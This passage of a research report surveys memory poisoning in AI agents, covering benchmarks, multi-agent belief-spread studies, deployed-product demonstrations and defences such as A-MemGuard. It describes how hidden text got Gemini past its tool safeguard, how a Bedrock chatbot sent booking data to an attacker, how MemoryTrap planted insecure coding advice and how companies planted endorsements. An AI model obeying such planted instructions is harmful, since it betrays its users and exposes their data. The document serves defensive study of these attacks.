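Write-back means saving an agent's output to the memory that it and other agents later read. It can create copies of a false entry unintentionally. The complaints agent retrieves the planted refund limit, quotes it to a customer and saves a summary of the conversation. The memory now holds the false limit twice, under the names of two trusted agents. The next agent that looks up the limit finds both entries, relies on them and may save a third.

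Copies can also displace the true entry. If the refunds agent retrieves only two entries and a copy of the planted rule scores as well as the original, the rule and its copy fill both places. The agent then does not see the true limit of 500 euros or the conflict that might have warned it.

Yang and colleagues saw such copies build up in a single agent's memory. In a shared store, the copies can also look like agreement among agents.

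### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to test which rules for admitting claims to shared memory can handle copied claims. Its live simulation runs for six rounds, with six agents and a consumer that must answer using only the shared store. Each round, the agents read their assigned sources and the claims already in the store, then propose new claims. An admission policy can admit a claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. Other agents can retrieve a claim only after the policy admits it.

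In one scenario, an agent reads a web text that says an invented county board appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another agent reads that it appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official record that confirms Kyle. The researchers wrote all the scenarios, so they know which claims are true and which sources copy others. The false claims are scripted, and no attacker adapts them to the policy, so the results show how policies handle false claims but not how often an attack would succeed.

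The researchers ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model played all six agents and the consumer. They compared eight policies:

- *Private only* admits nothing.
- *Share all* admits everything.
- *Majority vote* admits a claim if more sources support it than contradict it. In the live simulation, one supporting source is enough if nothing visible contradicts the claim.
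- *Independence vote* merges near-identical texts and then requires two separate groups of supporting sources.
- *DEPEN*, a method from database research, uses patterns of agreement to estimate which sources copy others, and gives suspected copies less weight.
- *Review all correlated* sends claims with related sources to review.
- *Source-type gate* admits a recent claim from a source labelled as authoritative, such as an official register, if nothing contradicts it.
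- *Language-model judge* asks a model to decide from the same information.

The table shows the range across the four models. It omits DEPEN and the review rule because they made the same decisions as the independence vote with three of the models and similar ones with Claude. The last column covers only scenarios that contain a true answer.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Consumer gave the false answer | Consumer gave the true answer |
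|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language-model judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Only the source-type gate kept false answers rare while still letting the consumer give the true answer more than half the time. The independence vote also reduced false answers, but only by rejecting almost every claim, and it admitted an even smaller share of the true claims than of the false ones.

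The results for majority vote show why a high refusal rate can mislead. With Llama, the policy refused 89% of the false claims, yet the consumer was exposed to false entries almost as often (98%) as under share all. Llama's agents proposed the same falsehoods repeatedly, and each one had to be accepted only once to enter the shared memory.

As a judge, Qwen admitted every claim, while Llama and Claude cut the consumer's exposure roughly in half. With Claude as judge, however, the consumer gave the true answer in only 40% of cases, compared with 73% under share all.

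The benchmark also has a static half, which scores policies on 400 test cases built from public fact-checking data and Wikipedia citations. A fixed rule requiring two independent sources defines the correct decision in each case. Two simple statistical classifiers trained on similar cases made the correct decision about 65% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the best hand-written policy. This suggests that the hand-written policies leave useful information unused. But the scores measure agreement with the researchers' rule, so the classifiers have not necessarily learned to recognise true claims.

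### One false entry and no other source

Across 553 cases in which the store held one false claim and no true one, agents asserted the false claim 97% to 99% of the time. When the policy had admitted nothing, the consuming agent always said it did not know. The source-type gate's low rate of false answers therefore comes from keeping false claims out of the store, since the consuming agent rarely rejected those that got in.

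This high rate is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem, because the consumer had no other source, and its instructions described the store as a memory of vetted beliefs and allowed it to use nothing else. A model that followed these instructions had no permitted way to doubt a lone entry. An agent with another source might do better, as Kwon found that models did when they could consult an accurate staff directory.

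A competing true claim made a large difference. When the consumer saw one true and one false claim, it gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and gave both answers in another 46. Counting both outcomes, the false answer appeared in 60% of tests with Qwen, 43% with Gemma, 33% with Llama and 16% with Claude. Claude was no more resistant than the small models when nothing contradicted the false claim, but it repeated the claim much less often than they did when a true claim contradicted it.

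This protection weakened when three or more false claims appeared beside a true one. The share of purely false answers rose to 42%, although only 24 tests covered this case. All the tests with competing claims also came from scenarios like the county appointment, in which an official record confirms the truth, so a true entry without such a record might help less.

### Rewording and relabelling

In some scenarios, an agent received two sources for the same false claim, the second copied from the first. The researchers varied the form of the copy. The table shows how often the agent then gave the false answer, based on 40 tests per figure.

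| Policy | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Language-model judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independence vote | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The independence vote merged exact copies but usually counted a reworded copy as a second source, because the two texts were no longer similar enough. This is a serious weakness in a team of language models, which routinely rephrase what they read.

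The source-type gate rejected the reworded copy when it was labeled "web text" but usually admitted it when it was labeled "official record". The gate did not detect the copying in either case, so it protects a store only as well as the system that assigns the labels. It would admit a forged policy document that a company's software had filed as company policy. The gate also blocks true claims that lack official backing. In one group of scenarios it admitted nothing, and the consumer never gave the true answer.

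Li and colleagues also tested components of two existing systems. One of them, Mem0, merges new entries with similar existing ones. When it replaced the benchmark's own store under the share-all policy, it merged 67% of the admitted claims into existing entries in the Gemma tests and 86% in the Llama tests. The consumer still gave the false answer in 32% to 51% of tests, about as often as with the original store. Merging removes the extra copies but leaves one, which is enough to mislead a consumer with no other information.

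The other component was the consistency check from A-MemGuard, a defence that compares a candidate memory with related ones. It rejected no false claims with Qwen or Claude, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. With Claude, it held back about a third of the true claims. Each false claim came with a source text that supported it, so there was no inconsistency to detect.

### Why perfect knowledge of copying is not enough

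A policy that had the lineage of every source could detect copies even when they were reworded. Li and colleagues gave the independence vote this information, which no real policy has, and tested it with Qwen and Claude. It refused every copy, exact or reworded, but it also refused true claims if their second source was a copy. When the second source was independent, it admitted 19 of 20 false claims and 18 of 20 true ones.

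The arithmetic of the refund limit explains this result. Lineage can be used to count the independent reports, each of which multiplies the odds by 4, but not to tell whether those reports are correct. Two independent reports raise the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A policy that admitted every claim with this much support would be wrong one time in five.

The benchmark probably makes it look more common than it is for independent sources to make the same error, because its scenarios include such errors by design. In practice, two honest mistakes rarely match, since there are many possible wrong values for a refund limit. An attacker can create a match deliberately by putting the same false figure into two documents with no visible connection. A record that begins when the documents enter the system would show two separate sources, even though they share an origin.

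Asking agents to report their own copying does not fill this gap, because the number of copies they declare depends partly on the model's reporting habits. The researchers told the agents to name any stored claim that a new claim relied on. Qwen's agents never did so in the base scenarios, while Llama's often did.

### Does write-back increase the harm?

If write-back strengthens false beliefs, preventing agents from reading the shared store should reduce the harm. Li and colleagues tested this under the share-all policy, in 60 configurations with Claude and 60 with Qwen, while still letting the consumer read the store.

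| Measure | Claude, reading on | Claude, reading off | Qwen, reading on | Qwen, reading off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per configuration | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims proposed per configuration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False claims written, in total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Consumer gave the false answer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

Claude's agents proposed about three quarters fewer claims when they could not read the store, so most of their claims had depended on reading it. But almost all of the false entries remained, because they came straight from the agents' assigned sources. Under share all, the store admitted each false claim the first time an agent proposed it, so repetition could not make its admission more likely.

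Two gaps limit what this result shows. The researchers did not run the comparison with a policy that counts supporters, where repetition should matter most. They also left out Llama, the model for which write-back looked most harmful. Under share all, Llama's agents proposed more than seven false claims per configuration, while the other three models averaged fewer than one.

A second study, *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also found that falsehoods can spread widely without write-back. The researchers placed one fabricator, an agent that promoted a false claim, among five honest agents. For ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, updated private memories and searched a simulated web, and the fabricator published an article supporting the claim every round. In the main experiments, honest agents that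 accepted the claim also published articles, which the researchers call victim write-back. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing.

One fabricator can create a lot of apparent evidence. By the tenth round, the web held ten of its articles, and a search returned only three pages. An honest agent could therefore find three articles that agreed, all written by the same fabricator.

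### Beliefs that outlast their source

Yu and colleagues used 540 false claims about invented entities, in subjects from commerce to mathematics. When they simply asked ten models about the claims, none accepted more than 9.1%. After ten rounds in the network, average acceptance among the honest agents ranged from 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, with Claude Opus 5 at 39.9% and GPT-5.5 at 50.4%. Larger models did not consistently accept fewer claims.

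Four Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims and even 82.4% of the impossible ones. No page on the web mentioned the invented entities before the fabricator began, so honest agents could find no direct evidence against the claims. In this respect, the experiment resembles the benchmark's cases with a single uncontested claim.

Silencing the fabricator halfway through made almost no difference. With Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance five rounds later was within one percentage point of its earlier level, however plausible the claims were. The articles and the agents' memories remained, and either could have sustained the belief. An operator who blocks the source of a planted refund limit faces the same problem until someone also corrects the entries.

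Corrections worked better than precautions. Acceptance of the false claim was 84.4% without any defence and 79.7% when the researchers reminded agents to think independently. Labelling the original web pages as official lowered it only to 83.4%, probably because those pages didn't mention the invented entities. Articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. Both work only if someone has already identified the falsehood. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, agents' false claims stayed in the store because none of the policies withdrew entries, although the store allowed it.

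### Copies that change along the way

Ideas can also spread because each agent that adopts them decides to pass them on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied this with goals and ideologies ranging from a love of whales to AI dominance over humans. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project. The researchers instructed one of them to spread an idea by private message, and counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

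Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Spread also depended on which agents could communicate with each other. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, few ideas spread beyond that second agent to the rest of the team.

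A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and lost their context window after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an infected agent passes on the idea with probability p at each meeting, the idea tends to keep spreading when that agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than four if p is 25%.

Some ideas survived ten such steps largely intact, but others kept spreading while their content changed. An ideology of American dominance, for example, turned into a note about the agents' dependence on their own hardware and operating system. Comparing the first and last texts would give little sign that one came from the other. Rewording within a single step was enough to defeat the independence vote, and many steps can hide the connection even better.

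### When agreement persuades and when a majority corrects

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, measured how much agreement among other agents can override what a model already knows. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, then put each model in a group whose other members argued for the same wrong answer. Those members were following the researchers' instructions, so their agreement was no better evidence than a single report. The main measure was the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

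The researchers measured this rate twice, once during the conversation and once in a new session where the model received only a summary of the discussion. Some models recovered in the new session. In groups whose members had assigned roles, such as expert or doubter, GPT-5's rate fell from 31.03% to 1.67%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell only from 63.67% to 55.63%. In groups without roles, Llama3.1-8B's rate rose from 61.69% to 85.13%, so a summary can also entrench a false belief.

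GPT-5's figure of 1.67% does not fit the paper's other results. GPT-5 got 17.63% of the questions wrong on its own, so its error rate after the discussion could be at most

17.63% + 1.67% × 82.37% ≈ 19.0%

The paper reports 39.33%. The groups without roles showed a similar fall, from 27.42% to 2.96%, which is consistent with the corresponding error rate. GPT-5's recovery is therefore plausible, but the result without roles is better evidence for it.

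Larger groups had more influence up to a point. Without roles, the share of overturned answers rose from about 37% with one other agent to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. With roles, it peaked at six agents and then declined. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, well-coordinated group made the models suspicious. The multiple-choice format makes these effects easy to measure but leaves out the open-ended discussion of a working team.

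A group can also correct an error if most of its members have not seen the falsehood. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to some or all of the agents in a team of three and let the team discuss a question. None of the agents intended to deceive. On questions that required common sense, one misinformed agent reduced accuracy only about a quarter as much as three did.

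To find out whether discussion itself helped, the researchers compared each debate with a simple vote among three answers given separately, with the same number coming from misinformed agents. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was worse. The majority usually outvoted the dissenter without changing its answer. In teams of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Discussion helped mainly when most of the team was misinformed, beating the simple vote by up to 24 percentage points.

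This kind of correction depends on the other agents having separate information. A shared store can undermine it by giving them all the same false entry. Becker and colleagues tested the equivalent case, in which all three agents had read the misleading passage. Together, the agents scored 16 to 45 percentage points lower than a single agent that had not read it.

Telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy in this case by up to 18 points when the team voted, and it did no measurable harm when the information was true. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a brief warning about self-spreading ideas also made agents almost immune to them. The reminder tested by Yu and colleagues helped much less, possibly because their claims were about invented entities. An agent that doubts a passage about a familiar subject can fall back on its own knowledge,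 and one that doubts an ideology can return to its assigned task. But an agent that doubts the shop's refund limit has no such fallback, so it needs another source.

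## What has been found in deployed products

Laboratory experiments show that agents can store a planted entry and act on it. They do not show how often this happens in products that people use. Evidence from such products comes in three grades:

- *Demonstration.* A researcher plants an entry in a real product, which shows that the attack is possible under the conditions the researcher chose.
- *Observed attempt.* Someone outside research tries to plant entries in real users' memories. This shows that people consider the attack worth trying, but not that it works.
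- *Confirmed harm.* An investigation traces a loss back to a planted entry.

The main cases are all demonstrations or attempts, and all of them concern one user's private memory.

| Case | Grade | What was planted | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Demonstration | False facts and lasting instructions | Restrictions on memory |
| Gemini, 2025 | Demonstration | False facts about the user | Low risk rating; no fix by the time of publication |
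| Amazon Bedrock Agents, 2025 | Demonstration on a test chatbot | Instructions to send out data | Advice to switch on existing protections |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Demonstration | Insecure programming advice | Memories removed from the system prompt |
| "Summarize with AI" links, 2026 | Observed attempts | Endorsements of companies | New protections in Microsoft's Copilot |

### ChatGPT and Gemini

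Security researcher Johann Rehberger carried out the earliest of these demonstrations in September 2024. According to *Memory Poisoning in AI Agents*, by the security vendor Akto, he showed that a malicious document or web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that affected every later conversation. Techzine reports that he made ChatGPT treat it as fact that its user was 102 years old, and that chatbot developers then restricted their memory features. Akto lists the case under real-world incidents, although it was a researcher's demonstration.

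When Rehberger tested Google's Gemini, it generally did not use sensitive tools while processing untrusted text, according to *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. This safeguard seemed to cover the tool that saves memories.

Rehberger got around the safeguard with what Dash and colleagues call conditional command insertion. He asked Gemini to summarise a document whose hidden text told it to save false facts when the user gave an ordinary reply. When he gave that reply, Gemini saved the facts as if he had requested it, and later gave the planted age when asked how old he was. The safeguard applied while Gemini was reading the document, but the hidden instruction was still in the context window at the next turn.

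Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. These ratings have some basis, since the user has to open a hostile document and then continue the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice with a link to the stored memories whenever it saves one. Rehberger objects that getting someone to continue a conversation is probably easy, and that the effect on an individual can still be significant. He recommended that Gemini ask the user before saving a memory. Google had not fixed the problem when he published, but had left open the possibility of doing so.

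### Amazon Bedrock Agents

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked the step in which an agent summarises a session. The researchers built a travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents, kept Amazon's standard prompts and gave each user a separate memory. When memory is on, the service has a model summarise each session and adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

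The attack began when the user gave the chatbot a link to a malicious page. The text of that page was the only part of the summariser's input that an outsider controlled. The researchers disguised some of the text so that the model took it for part of the summariser's own instructions. The chatbot's reply looked normal because the hidden text had nothing to do with the user's question and took effect only when the session ended. When the user came back several days later to book another trip, the chatbot made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server without telling the user.

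Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in Amazon's platform. Its researchers had left Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for such attacks, switched off. Amazon told them that the filter provides effective protection, and Unit 42 accepts that the filter and a standard check on user input can stop this attack, but it reports no test with either on. The demonstration shows what can happen to an unprotected agent, but not how well the protections work or how many customers use them.

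### Claude Code

Cisco tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with an attack called MemoryTrap. The tested version loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, so the model treated their contents as high-level instructions.

The attack starts during a routine task, when a user asks Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offers to install the project's packages. Once the user approves, a script in the project runs and overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. The script also changes the settings so that the attacker's text accompanies every later request and memory loading turns back on if the user disables it. The effects lasted across sessions, projects and restarts.

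Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a set phrase, and Claude Code followed it every time. They then planted insecure practices and asked Claude Code where to store the secret key for an outside service. It recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code, advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning.

This attacker could already run programs with the user's permissions, which is a serious breach even without memory poisoning. Planting a memory makes the attack persist and disguises it, because the harmful advice comes later from a tool the user trusts. Anthropic says that scripts running as the user are allowed by design to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. It nevertheless removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gives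 a planted entry less authority but does not stop a script from writing one.

Cisco documented MemoryTrap persisting only on one user's machine. In an interview with Help Net Security, Cisco's Idan Habler says the attack might also spread to other users and to subagents, which are helper agents that handle part of a task. Help Net Security goes further in its introduction to the interview, saying that the attack shows how one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents.

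Unit 42 examined Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, another Amazon service for running agents, and found that the permissions created by its starter toolkit pose a significant security risk. An attacker who controls one agent could reach the data of others, including their memories. The attacker could use this access to poison those memories only if it allowed writing as well as reading.

### Forcepoint's travel assistant

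A scenario from the security company Forcepoint received press coverage in August 2026 but belongs to none of the three grades. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes an assistant that reads a web page with hidden text about a fake emergency booking service. The assistant stores the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake service.

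The accompanying simulation is a short program with no language model, and it tests no real product. Its "vulnerable agent" repeats whatever stored text it retrieves, so the outcome follows from how Faizan wrote it. He calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* nevertheless describes it as an example in which a travel assistant "was poisoned".

Faizan also proposes a defence that scores each memory for risk before the system stores it. The system would record the memory's source and whether a user had confirmed it. It could then reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user about it. The score depends partly on the reputation of the source, for which he gives no points, and partly on four other signals:

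| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording meant to shape the agent's future behaviour | 30 |
| A contact, web domain or supplier new to the organisation | 30 |
| A conflict with an existing memory | 40 |
| A change to a sensitive subject, such as payment instructions | 20 |

The false refund limit of 5,000 euros would get 40 points for its conflict with the true limit and perhaps 20 as a payment instruction, for a total of 60. But if the true limit were not in the store, or the system did not detect the conflict, the false limit would get only the 20 points.

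The simulation instead adds 25 points to a memory's score for each of four patterns in its wording, such as claims of authority or urgency, and another 25 if no user has confirmed the memory. The agent refuses to use any memory that scores 50 or more. The false refund limit matches none of the patterns, so it scores 25 and the agent uses it. A genuine but unconfirmed note telling staff to contact the official helpdesk would score 75, so the agent would refuse to use it.

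Faizan reports no tests of either scheme on real memories, so the schemes' error rates are unknown. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that scoring makes poisoning harder for the attacker but does not change how an agent treats an entry that gets through.

### Companies that tried to plant endorsements

The best evidence that people outside research attempt memory poisoning comes from Microsoft. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts meant to influence what assistants remembered, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. The AI-written summary in the OECD's entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), refers to "over 50 companies", but that figure appears to be the number of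 prompts.

The links typically sat behind buttons for summarising a web page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. The assistant received this text as if the user had typed it, so a rule against obeying instructions in outside documents might not apply.

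Most of the examples Microsoft published were brief endorsements, but the most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising. One prompt came from a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to websites. The tools' makers market them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers. Microsoft believes these tools explain how quickly the practice spread.

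The 60-day review counted attempts, so it does not establish whether anyone clicked the links in the emails, whether an assistant saved the endorsements, or whether the endorsements changed later recommendations. Microsoft offers its customers a search that identifies clicks on such links, but it published no figures for clicks or saved memories. It showed an assistant storing an endorsement of a fictional website. Its example of an executive who signs a large contract after a biased recommendation is also hypothetical.

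Microsoft says that the success of memory poisoning varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot, its own assistant. Copilot now filters prompts, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets users view and delete their memories. Microsoft doesn't say what the makers of the other assistants did.

The count probably misses much of the practice, because it comes from a review of email and so leaves out buttons on pages that nobody emailed. Microsoft also warns that an assistant persuaded to trust a company's website might go on to trust comments strangers leave there, which the company did not intend. It reports no case of this.

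### Do criminals use memory poisoning?

In November, nine months after Microsoft's report, O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, told her that the demonstrations came mostly from researchers.

Microsoft, by contrast, had suggested that the technique was "already widespread". The two accounts are compatible because Microsoft says every case it found involved a real business, "not hackers or scammers", whereas the practitioners were discussing criminals. "Widespread" is also a rather strong word for 31 companies, even if the true number is higher.

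Criminals already hide instructions for AI assistants in ordinary messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports on research published in October 2026 by the security company Barracuda. One invoice email contained hidden text instructing an assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task. This was prompt injection and not memory poisoning, because the instruction was aimed at the summary the assistant was writing. Criminals could use the same kind of email to attempt memory poisoning. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was.

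Harmful agent skills are another borderline case, since they also last beyond one session. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security analyzed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the agent skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or related manipulation, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out. These figures cover components that someone published for others to install, not false entries that agents wrote to their own memories.

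### The absence of confirmed harm

As of December 2026, no publicly known case appears to meet the standard for confirmed harm, which requires evidence that an outsider planted an entry, that an agent retrieved it in a later session, and that someone suffered a loss as a result.

The lack of reported harm is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A customer who receives a biased recommendation may see nothing unusual, and a company that investigates a bad payment may blame the model. Microsoft notes that users may not realise that someone has altered their assistant's memory. A simpler explanation is that criminals who want quick money may prefer attacks that work immediately, since a planted memory has an effect only if someone later makes a suitable request.

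### How OWASP and MITRE classify it

OWASP lists the problem as ASI06, "Memory and Context Poisoning", in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which came out on 9 December 2025 according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*. The category is broader than this report's definition of memory poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also lists poisoned document collections, poisoned context windows and effects that cross from one agent to another under it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* places both the Gemini demonstration and contamination that spreads between cooperating agents in this category.

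An entry on the OWASP list reflects expert judgement about a risk and does not show how often it occurs. In a post for OWASP, a co-lead of the ASI06 entry calls MemoryTrap a very real example of the risk. The co-lead works at Cisco, which discovered MemoryTrap, so the post is not an independent assessment of the attack's importance.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists "AI Agent Context Poisoning" as AML.T0080 and its memory subtype as AML.T0080.000. MITRE classifies the technique's purpose as "Persistence".

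A third-party copy of the MITRE entry rates the technique as "Demonstrated", which means it has worked in research or controlled settings. Microsoft, however, classifies the promotional links under the memory subtype and describes them as real-world attempts. The copy may be out of date, or MITRE may want evidence that such attempts succeed before it raises the rating.

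## Defences that judge what a memory says

Many defences inspect the content of an entry, either when the system writes it to memory or when it retrieves it. If an entry looks false or harmful, the system can reject it, quarantine it, or keep it but give it less weight. *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* describes a system that quarantines contested content in a separate "Flagged Bin". *MemGuard* (2026) describes one that adjusts weights. It stores the results of checks with each entry and uses them to rank, merge and retire entries. The paper's tests covered ordinary work such as programming and web browsing, so they do not show how the system would handle an attacker.

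Checking an entry when it is written to memory can keep a false entry away from every agent, but the check has to judge the entry before anyone knows which request will retrieve it. A check at retrieval can take the request into account, though it adds work to every request.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it examines | Likely result for the false refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Whether the text resembles known attacks | Passes, because it contains no command |
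| Trust score with decay | Several signals combined into one number, which falls as the entry ages | Depends on the signals and the threshold |
| Consistency check | Whether the entry agrees with its source or with other memories | Passes unless the true limit is there to contradict it |
| Model as judge | Whatever the judge's instructions list | Depends on whether the judge can see the shop's real policy |

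Real systems often combine these checks, for example by including a judge's verdict in a trust score. Classifiers have the most obvious gap, since the tools that Dash and colleagues tested missed most plain falsehoods. Any check that reads one entry at a time can also miss harm spread over several. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes such an attack, MemCollusion, which combines individually harmless fragments into a harmful whole. A judge model can interpret text more flexibly than a classifier, but it may lack the relevant facts, as did the auditing agent that Ahn and Chang tested on medical claims.

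### How A-MemGuard compares memories

A-MemGuard is a consistency check that compares the reasoning to which different memories lead. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, designed it because a planted entry can look harmless by itself. They cite an earlier benchmark in which models acting as detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries. The defence works in five steps:

1. *Retrieve.* The agent retrieves several memories for the request, four by default.
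2. *Reason.* The model takes each memory separately and writes out how it bears on the request. The system reduces this text to a path, which is a chain of things and the relations between them.
3. *Compare.* A scoring function measures how far each path deviates from the group. The system drops any memory whose path exceeds a set threshold.
4. *Record.* The system saves each rejected path as a "lesson" in a second store.
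5. *Revise.* The agent plans its action from the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider it.

Suppose the refunds agent retrieves four records of earlier refunds. In three of them, an agent asked a manager to approve an amount above 500 euros. In the fourth, which an attacker planted, an agent paid 1,200 euros without asking. Because the agent in the fourth record acted differently from those in the other three, the system drops that record before the refunds agent decides what to do.

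The method assumes that planted entries are a small minority and that they lead to visibly different reasoning. To support the second assumption, Wei and colleagues compared the relations in reasoning from harmless and malicious records and found an average overlap of less than 1%.

### What the headline figure measures

Wei and colleagues write in their abstract that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure matches their results for the retrieval stage, where they measured whether planted records got through to the agent. The attack's final effect fell by less. The table shows results against AgentPoison, the trigger-phrase attack, with two models and two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

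| Agent and setup | Planted records got through | Attack succeeded in the end | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.13% | 100% → 36.17% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Health records, Llama, DPR | 100% → 2.12% | 100% → 36.17% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| Health records, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.13% | 100% → 12.77% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Health records, Llama, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.38% | 48.9% → 39.2% |
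| Questions, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 20.00% → 1.96% | 36.00% → 23.25% | 63.0% → 76.7% |
| Questions, Llama, DPR | 37.50% → 0% | 48.14% → 42.85% | 51.9% → 66.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 25.00% → 5.88% | 28.18% → 17.99% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
| Questions, Llama, REALM | 31.57% → 17.85% | 53.84% → 34.37% | 59.5% → 54.2% |

Relative to the undefended agent, the attack's final success fell by 64% to 94% for the health-record agent, but by only 11% to 36% for the question-answering agent. The question-answering figures may understate the defence's effect. With Llama and DPR, the attack counted as successful in 42.85% of cases even though no planted record got through. Some of those cases were probably ordinary mistakes that happened to match the attacker's goal.

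A-MemGuard lowered the health-record agent's accuracy on ordinary work by about 12 percentage points in one setup and 10 in another, though Wei and colleagues call its effect on such work minimal. In every setup, accuracy was higher with A-MemGuard than with any of the three rival defences they tested.

A-MemGuard reduced the success rate of MINJA, the attack that works through ordinary questions, from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 23.3% with Llama. In a test with a team of agents, A-MemGuard raised the share of completed tasks from 80% to 95%. A plain auditing model reached 86.7% and did almost as well as A-MemGuard on a separate score for errors.

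When the defended health-record agent retrieved eight memories instead of two, the attack's final success rate fell from 42.13% to 4.25%. But Sunil and colleagues found that retrieving more records made the attack more successful against an undefended agent. Retrieving more records gives planted ones more chances to reach the agent, but it also gives a consensus check more legitimate records to compare them with.

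### When the majority is wrong

Karamchandani and colleagues report that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries but fails when an attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree with one another. They propose a competing defence, so an independent test would be useful, but the failure follows from A-MemGuard's design. If three of the refunds agent's four records are forgeries that agree, the genuine record deviates from the consensus, so A-MemGuard would drop it and save its correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

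Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that A-MemGuard does not apply to memories that hold facts, because facts come with no reasoning to compare. This may be too strong, since it has the model write out reasoning for whatever it retrieves. But the comparison needs several memories about the same matter, and a well-kept store would hold only one entry for the refund limit. Sunil and colleagues also object that the defence needs direct access to the memory, which customers of a hosted agent may not have.

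A consistency check can also compare an entry with the source it cites. Suppose the intake agent saves the limit of 5,000 euros with a reference to the outsider's attachment. The attachment does give that figure, so the entry passes. The check can catch an agent that misreads a document or invents a figure, but it doesn't test whether the document is true.

### Trust scores in a health-record agent

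The health-record study by Sunil and colleagues tested a natural protection and an artificial one. The natural one was a memory that already held legitimate records, which made MINJA far less successful. It seems to have worked differently in the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate of successful injection fell from 100% to 26.67%, which they attribute to correct records about the patient taking the places of the planted ones. With Llama, the rate stayed at 99.95%, but the model did not follow the planted records, and they suggest it imitated the correct examples instead.

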